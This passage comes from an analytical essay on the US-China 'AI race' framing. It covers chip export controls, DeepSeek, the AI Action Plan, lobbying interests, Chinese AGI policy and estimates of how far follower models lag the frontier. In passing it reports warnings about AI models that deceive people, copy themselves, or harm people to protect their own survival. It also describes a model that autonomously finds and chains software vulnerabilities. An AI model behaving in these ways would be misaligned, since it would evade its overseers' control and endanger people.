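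The theory makes more sense as business strategy. Sacks said that "diffusion", the spread of a technology to other users and countries, had become a dirty word in Washington, even though it is how technology companies win. Developers build for the systems that customers already have, so an early lead in customers can attract more customers. Countries that cannot buy American AI may buy Chinese AI and stay with it. Krishnan also rejected the rival theory's premise that AGI is imminent, calling it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. If AGI is far away, keeping chips out of China brings less benefit and loses more sales.

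Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, similarly argued that export controls were "misguided" and that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to perfect its own.

Amodei and Krishnan disagreed about this at the same Axios conference. Amodei argued from Krishnan's own measure, market share, that even older American chips help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that each sale denies revenue to Huawei and slows its development. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers would improve with a protected home market. Axios noted that the government was also demanding a cut of Nvidia's export sales to China, which takes money from the American side. The argument continued in January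 2026, when the administration moved to allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

### One Chinese model, two lessons

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. It came close to the best American models on some tasks, apparently at much lower cost, and anyone could download it. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent.

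Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump "was right to rescind" an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 is good evidence that the race was competitive, but it is hardly any evidence that American companies would have done better without the order.

Within days, Amodei drew the opposite policy lesson in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He first argued that DeepSeek's results were less surprising than they seemed. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. The model underlying R1 was close in quality to American models 7 to 10 months older, so its low cost was roughly in line with that trend. DeepSeek also reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.

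He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. If China got them, there would be two AI superpowers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, America and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. He argued that because AI can help build better AI, that lead might become a "durable advantage". This argument gives more weight to self-improvement than his essay of three months earlier did. He concluded that R1 made chip controls "even more existentially important" than they had been the week before.

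People interested in adoption could draw a third lesson from DeepSeek's success, that America had made a mistake by offering too few good models that people could download. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and use, and that correcting this should be the priority.

R1 did little to settle which theory was right, because believers in either would fear a cheap and capable Chinese model. Amodei even took DeepSeek's mixture of permitted and apparently smuggled chips as a sign that the controls were working. Probably nothing DeepSeek could have released that month would have changed his policy or Sacks's. Later releases can, however, test Amodei's prediction that several companies could build good reasoning models only for a short time, before rising costs separated them again.

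### The AI Action Plan

Sacks and Krishnan produced the July 2025 Action Plan, which contains more than 90 recommendations (Goldman, 2025). Its opening lines state their theory that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The administration proposed selling allies the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, applications and standards together, and said that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that would drive customers to America's rivals. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as a lesson from mobile networks, where Huawei often won contracts by bundling equipment with finance and support.

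Other passages fit the race to AGI better. The administration called denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security, and wanted to explore ways to verify where chips are. It asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. It also wanted government experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that dangers found in American models would soon appear in foreign ones, which makes sense if rivals are not far behind.

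The two parts of the Plan conflict mostly over China, which is both the main adversary and a very large market. In the Plan, the administration favoured denying China access to chips, but it had just reversed its policy against selling China one of Nvidia's. Geoff Gertz of CNAS wrote that many allies were wondering what the American strategy on chip controls was. Officials could defend either decision as a way to "win the race", so the phrase did not help them choose.

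Janet Egan, also of CNAS, said that American companies had concentrated on reaching AGI and had underinvested in practical applications, which foreign partners wanted most. A company that leads the race to AGI may therefore be neglecting the race to supply those applications.

Some advocates of the first theory have since moved towards the second. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that "race" can give a false impression of a finish line, and described a continuing contest on four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. It praised the administration's exports of American AI but ranked intelligence first. It also kept much of the urgency that had depended on a finish line. It wanted to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" before the chance passed, and argued that an advantage in chips leads to better algorithms and then to a lasting lead in AI.

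### Who promoted the race, and what they stood to gain

Companies cited the race to support requests that often had little to do with each other. Transformer collected most of the examples below.

| Who | How they invoked the race | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and in every proposal | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data |
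| Scale AI, a supplier of AI data and services | Full-page *Washington Post* advertisement in January 2025: "America Must Win the AI War" | Defence work; it had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Palantir, a defence software company | Its chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Military contracts; it won some worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Lighter rules for the AI companies it backs |
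| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about America's "competitive edge" | Fewer separate state laws for Meta to follow |
| Nvidia | Argued that America wins by sharing its technology | Chip sales abroad, including in China |

OpenAI's request on copyright is the clearest case of the argument being stretched. Freer use of other people's books and articles might help American companies compete, but it would save OpenAI money with or without a race. The contracts in the table show that Scale AI and Palantir had a lot to gain, but not that talk of China won them the contracts, since the Pentagon may have wanted the products anyway.

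Some of these interests had connections inside the White House. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

Supporters of chip controls also had money and connections. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Mainframes*. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Several people who worked on the 2022 controls had overlapped at CSET or in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation's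 interest was mostly in seeing its ideas adopted, since it did not sell chips or models.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and in 2026 it also asked for legal action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models. The Decoder reported that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund around the time he published his essays. Transformer put the fund at more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres, so it profits when companies build more, whichever country wins.

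Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. The article draws on the author's research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing critic of the race framing. It discloses the funding and names the funder among those who spread the story, which is some reassurance.

### The advocates' best case

The strongest part of the case for an American lead is that AI could make dictatorships more secure, which matters even if the race has no end point. Dictators have always depended on other people to watch, arrest and shoot their opponents, and those people can refuse. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both argue that AI could remove this limit. A ruler with obedient machines for police and soldiers would have little to fear from a coup or an uprising, and could watch every citizen at once. China's government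 already uses facial recognition and mass data collection to repress people in Xinjiang, so using AI this way would extend an existing practice.

Aschenbrenner adds that he prefers democracies because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies that can argue, experiment and correct their mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end that process wherever it ruled.

Anthropic gives a more immediate example. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. In a case like this, even a lead of a few months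 can matter, whether or not it would let the leading country conquer others.

These are good reasons to care who controls powerful AI. They are weaker reasons to build it quickly, because better security at laboratories, chip controls or an agreement with China might also reduce the danger. The worry about obedient machines also applies to elected leaders. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

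Anthropic would profit if people believed these claims, but that doesn't make them false. Palantir would sell more software whether China was a grave threat or only seemed to be one, so its enthusiasm is poor evidence either way. A speaker's interest in being believed is a good reason not to take their word for something outsiders cannot check, such as Sam Altman's reported claim in 2017 that China had a secret AGI project. It matters much less when the speaker offers an argument that anyone can examine. Motives are also hard to separate from beliefs, since someone who expects AGI by 2027 might well start an AI company or an investment fund for that reason. The same reasoning applies to the critics, some of whom also have funders.

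## What studies of news, hearings and Chinese policy texts show

Famous speeches are a poor guide to how common race framing is, because people remember them for being striking. For *Mainframes*, CSET instead searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for any description of AI development as a contest between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. The articles came from Reuters, a global news agency, and two American outlets, the military affairs site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. References to an arms race, a Sputnik moment or a "battle for talent" counted.

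The number of articles with this framing grew after 2012, but its share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses explained events, though a growing share called for change or criticised the framing. Those two uses were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion pieces alongside news, than in Reuters. Americans who used the framing to call for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Foreigners who did so came most often from the French and Russian governments. China's government is not among these sources, but the articles came from three English-language outlets, which would miss most of what Chinese officials say at home.

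The 2015 peak is compatible with Transformer's claim that American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, because the number of articles that use the framing can rise while its share of coverage falls. A newspaper might run 100 articles on AI one year, 30 of them about competition, and 1,000 a few years later, 200 of them about competition. Its readers would then see the framing far more often, even though its share had fallen from 30 to 20 per cent. The jump in Google results for "AI arms race" that Zwetsloot and colleagues reported in 2018 was also a rise in number, so it too is compatible with a falling share.

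CSET's category also covered much more than a race between the United States and China, including companies competing for engineers. It probably included news reports about the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, even though the letter's signatories wanted to prevent a race. Those reports may help explain the 2015 peak, but this is a guess, because the only explanation in CSET's summary is that reporting on AI later became more varied.

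The study is good evidence that people described AI as a contest before 2017. It does not settle the narrower claim that Americans began to describe it as a contest with China in that year. The data also end three years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how common the framing is now. Senior American officials still use it. In June 2026, Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* played clips of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and of Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, saying that China was second and trailing substantially.

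### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped statements into themes and found three that industry witnesses raised often and senators repeated. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that its development is inevitable. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", borrowing Ian Hogarth's phrase but widening it to include the idea that American companies build American values into their products.

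William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned them against adopting China's "state-driven approach" to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

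Leach concludes that the industry supplied these ideas and the senators took them up. The transcripts support only the weaker conclusion that both groups said similar things. Senators did not need witnesses to tell them about Chinese competition, since Ted Cruz had opened a hearing with it in 2016. Some passages that Leach classifies as AI nationalism also mention no rival, such as Sam Altman's request that new laws not stop small companies from innovating.

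Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so the study shows what form the argument took but not how often anyone made it. The industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear. Leach says that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but counts ten witnesses from industry and puts the total at 21 in one passage and 16 in another. The industry's share was therefore either about half or a little over 60 per cent.

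Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed the idea of a slowdown at the hearings without mentioning China. He said he did not think a pause in AI development was going to happen, and compared the situation to a gold rush in which everybody was trying to get to the gold. His comparison describes a commercial race, so if his reason was typical, persuading senators that China is not racing would remove only one of their grounds for thinking that nobody can slow AI down.

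### Echoes of the fear of Japan

Scholars of anti-Asian racism see attitudes older than the AI race in American language about China. Craig Smith, a correspondent for the National Security Commission on AI, wrote in 2019 that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius, and that its citizens accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In July 2023 Richard Moore, an Air Force general, argued that the American military would use AI more ethically because American society is Judeo-Christian and has a moral compass, which he said "not everybody" has.

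Remarks like these present a rivalry between two governments as one between civilisations. This makes cooperation look pointless, because governments can change their policies and sign agreements, but they can't negotiate over a cultural tradition such as Confucianism.

The precedent is the alarm in the 1980s about Japanese cars and computers. In Detroit in 1982, two men from the car industry beat Vincent Chin to death, blaming him for lost jobs. Chin was a Chinese American draughtsman with no connection to Japanese carmakers. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so hostility towards its technology cannot have come only from dislike of its government or fear of its army.

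The parallel has weaknesses. China is a military rival, which Japan was not, and people can criticize its government's repression for reasons unrelated to race. The quotations are also selected examples, so they show that influential people talked this way but not how many did.

Some of the harm to Chinese Americans is easier to document, though it is only loosely linked to AI. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran until 2022. An investigation by *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove prejudice, because a campaign against Chinese spying would produce a high figure even without bias. The investigation's more telling finding is that the China Initiative label spread from economic espionage to cases with almost any connection to China.

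### One word in three capitals

Official documents are a better guide to policy than newspapers, but they are hard to compare across languages. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to compare American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each place, they drew a network of terms, mostly by linking two terms if they appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. They then measured which terms had the most links and which most reliably appeared near "safety".

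| | Term with the most links | Term most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk (0.37) | Health (0.52) |
| United States | Risk (0.39) | Robustness (0.38) |
| China | Safety/security (0.29) | Stability (0.24) |

In the first column of figures, 1 would mean that a term was linked to every other term in its network. In the second, 0 means that two terms appear together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. European officials certify a product, American officials manage how well a system performs, and Chinese officials regulate what AI produces in order to protect social order.

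The result partly reflects the choice of documents, since a regulation about labelling AI-generated content will contain many words about content. The American texts also include an order that President Trump has revoked. The analysis covers words about safety and risk, not racing, so it does not test whether China thinks it is in a race.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is useful here mainly as a warning about translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the paper quotes a Chinese standard for generative AI that uses it in both senses. The standard calls for companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and also lists content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. An American who reads that China takes AI safety seriously may be thinking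 of deceptive or self-copying models, while many Chinese officials work mostly on controlling content.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case that China is not racing to superintelligence, in a 2026 book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He disputes the strong version of the race, in which the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reprints, he grants that AI may one day make such an advantage possible. He denies, however, that China is trying to get there first. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him.

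He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted economic growth that relied less on cheap exports, and hoped to get it by spreading AI through existing industries.

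The policy documents mostly support this. The AI+ Initiative is the fullest statement of China's national AI strategy, and according to Transformer it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the Internet+ initiative of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the *People's Daily*, officials at China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Electricity had no single winner, although some countries benefited from it more than others.

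China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, calling on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this as a sign that the government has not committed to any one approach, which seems right. But the plan is the country's main planning document, so any argument that relies on AGI's absence from the AI+ Initiative has to account for this mention. The translation problem applies here too, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal.

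The Chinese government's actions are easier to interpret than its policy texts. It has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require, according to Transformer. This is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race, because American companies are pursuing AGI even though the US government hasn't taken control of their computing power either.

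American companies also outspend Chinese ones on AI. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese company Zhipu with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, though, so a fair comparison would need totals for Alibaba and the other large Chinese technology companies.

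Low spending may also reflect a lack of means. Brookings attributes China's concentration on cheap, efficient models partly to policy and partly to necessity, since its companies have less money and cannot freely buy the best American chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly told Transformer that betting everything on more computing power would make little sense for laboratories with so little of it. A company that badly wanted AGI but lacked the money and chips to pursue it the American way might look much the same from outside as one that did not want it.

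When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China's government limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken every chip it could get. The decision therefore suggests that China's government is not in a hurry, though it might still expect a long contest and care more about having its own supply.

Much of the argument that China is not racing comes from a small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in *The Wire China* and has written other work with the *Transformer* article's author, and Rendall and colleagues cite him. The Brookings commentary is a useful check from outside this group. It also reports that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than American ones do, but it names two exceptions, the heads of two of China's most important AI companies.

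### The evidence that China wants AGI

Those two are Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. Transformer adds the head of Zhipu to the Chinese executives who have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bloomberg report that Wu had made AGI Alibaba's primary objective, and lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies now aiming for superintelligence. This counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that the race to AGI was being run between American companies. Wu's statements may have been aimed at investors, but the same may be true of American executives' statements, which are a large part of the evidence that an American race exists.

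CSET goes further and says the Chinese state is pursuing AGI too. It was replying to articles by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general. By then both men were criticising America for its narrow focus on AGI and praising China for putting AI to work throughout society. CSET agreed that American companies had bet too heavily on large language models. But it maintained that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI", and was backing several routes to it at once:

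- large language models like DeepSeek's;
- AI modelled on the brain;
- hybrids that connect computers to human brains;
- embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that learn by acting in the physical world.

Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely of these to produce an early form of AGI. This makes Chinese policy hard to classify. The five-year plan makes embodied AI a target industry, which Brookings treats as support for useful products such as robotaxis and delivery drones. CSET regards the same kind of work as research towards AGI as well. Officials may have both aims in mind, and subsidies for factory robots do not show which matters more to them. The plan's phrase about exploring "paths" to AGI fits CSET's account at least as well as Transformer's, since funding several routes is a way of exploring paths.

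CSET does not estimate the state's spending, and a country can pursue AGI without racing to it. Chinese leaders would be racing only if they also believed that reaching AGI second would mean a permanent loss, and CSET's article does not address whether they believe this.

Chinese officials do talk about getting ahead. Their 2017 plan, for example, set a date for world leadership in AI. This language is competitive, and an American official who said the same about China would surely count as using the race framing. But it is evidence of a contest for technological leadership in general, and offers little evidence of a race to AGI.

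Talk of superintelligence has become more common in China. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to discuss it and that some Americans had noticed. Two mainstream Chinese platforms, Sina Finance and *The Paper*, also ran an article about a forecast that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not bent on a race, but their judgement covers only what it says and does "in public".

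Chinese scientists had raised the subject well before that. Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts in both countries, beginning the Chinese search with the usual term for AGI. They found a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. Fang Binxing, a prominent network security expert, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to protect their own survival. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection cannot show how many Chinese experts disagreed.

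Chinese officials share some of this concern. The standard for generative AI warns companies about models that can copy themselves. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, the government supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

Such warnings are compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account, since someone can fear an intelligence explosion and still doubt that AGI is near. If Chinese leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion soon, they would have reason both to seek international limits and to try to reach that point before the Americans.

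### What the texts may leave out

All these documents are public, and a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to disclose it in a five-year plan. China's Global AI Governance Initiative also has a diplomatic purpose, so its statements about sharing AI with all countries are weak evidence of what officials privately want. Plans can also go out of date within a year, even when they are sincere.

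A secret programme on the American scale, however, would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a document. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI. According to Brookings, most of the leading Chinese models are open for anyone to download. This is limited evidence against the idea that China is pursuing a prize only one country can have, because a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models, gains users and goodwill by doing so, and could stop if it took the lead.

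A country can also compete without calling it a race. As the title of the Brookings commentary suggests, China is competing hard on efficiency, on the spread of its models abroad and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. David Sacks defines victory as market share, and by that definition these efforts make China a serious competitor. The claim that China is not racing is therefore plausible only for the race to AGI, and it is stronger for the Chinese government than for Alibaba or DeepSeek. It was also a little stronger when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made it in 2025, before the five-year plan mentioned AGI.

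## How quickly followers catch up with the leading models

A lead in AI is worth less the sooner others can match it. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from differences in how analysts measure the lag.

### Measuring the lag

Analysts measure a follower's lag as the time between the date the leading model reached a given test score and the date the follower matched it. They then average the lags across many levels of capability, or across every day in some period. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks, works only until the best models get nearly everything right, so most analysts use an index that combines many benchmarks.

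*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights (the trained parameters) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so analysts who measure the lag only on release days get shorter lags than those who average it over all days.

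The lag also depends on which release date is used. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October and promised to release the weights later. The lag would be 52 days if counted from that date.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model on its own index and counted back to the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose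 to six months.

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's method assigns each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results and compares them over time. On its scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high.

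DeepSeek's own benchmark results had implied a lag of only about two months. Both sets of results can be right, because the lag depends on the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on problems from a student mathematics contest, where neither had much room to improve. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which DeepSeek presumably did not, though the US government may welcome evidence that Chinese models are behind. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also favoured its own model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks that the company published for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the two top-rated models, on 19 of them.

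More generally, public benchmarks understate how far behind followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch thinks this is plausibly because developers of open models work harder at raising their public scores. Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. If a laboratory withholds its best model, as Anthropic largely did with Claude Mythos Preview, the lag is measured from a date after the laboratory reached that level of performance.

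A gap in scores does not measure a lag in time, although news reports often treat it as if it did. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, which Caixin described as near parity. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores are rising. In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models trailed the leader by an average of 8 points in early 2026, about 5 per cent of the leader's score. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained roughly 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

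### The newest estimates

Lags also differ by skill, and governments care most about hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a similar figure for October.

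| Follower and leader | When | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and leading models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with strict matching | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
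| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

Comparing open-weight models with the frontier now mostly means comparing Chinese models with it, though there are American ones too. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi.

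Measured in months, the lag looks roughly steady. Epoch's average rose slightly, while UK AISI's fell. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held", with Moonshot's model matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Raschka's lags at release vary without a trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

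The gap in points has grown recently. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that on 8 December the best Chinese model trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 4 in January. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives private questions 60 per cent of the weight. But according to Huxiu, the last six points were added in little over a month, when the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Scores also jump when new models are released. In October, Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

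None of these estimates covers Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in mid-November without releasing its weights. Bloomberg reported the company's claim that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but CAISI's experience with DeepSeek is a reason to wait for outside tests. Even with those tests, the estimated lag would depend on the method, as it does for an earlier Alibaba model. Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months before, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before. The lag is eight months if measured from the American model with the closest score, but about five if measured from when the leaders were clearly ahead.

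### Why a steady lag can hide a widening gap

When AI progress is faster, a lag of a few months between two models means a larger gap in capability. Similarly, two cars an hour apart on the same road are 50 kilometres apart if they travel at 50 kilometres an hour, and 100 kilometres apart if they travel at 100.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a follower *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a lag of 7.2 months and a doubling time of 7.2 months, the factor is 2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's newest estimate of the doubling time at about 3.6 months,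 which raises the factor to 4 for the same lag. When the leader can do 24-hour tasks, the follower can then do 6-hour tasks instead of 12-hour ones.

| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 7.2 months | Factor if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months (Epoch, open-weight models) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months (Epoch, Chinese models) | 2.0 | 3.8 |
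| 8 months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Even at a constant doubling time, the difference in hours keeps growing. If the leader is at 24 hours and the follower is at 12, one doubling later they are at 48 and 24, and the gap has grown from 12 hours to 24.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stayed the same throughout the lag, and that a follower who matches the leader on an index also matches it on long tasks. The second assumption probably favours followers, given how GLM-5.2 did on the longer of the British tests. The doubling time seems reliable, because when ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, it never changed by more than 10 per cent. However, the horizons of individual models could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

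It is less clear how much a factor of four matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, where the leading models now are, equal multiples of task length do seem about equally hard. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the horizons describe real work. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI, where the tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time are about 33 times shorter than projections based on METR's work suggest, and have been lengthening far more slowly. If he is right, the practical gap between leader and follower is also growing more slowly than in the table.

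### How followers catch up

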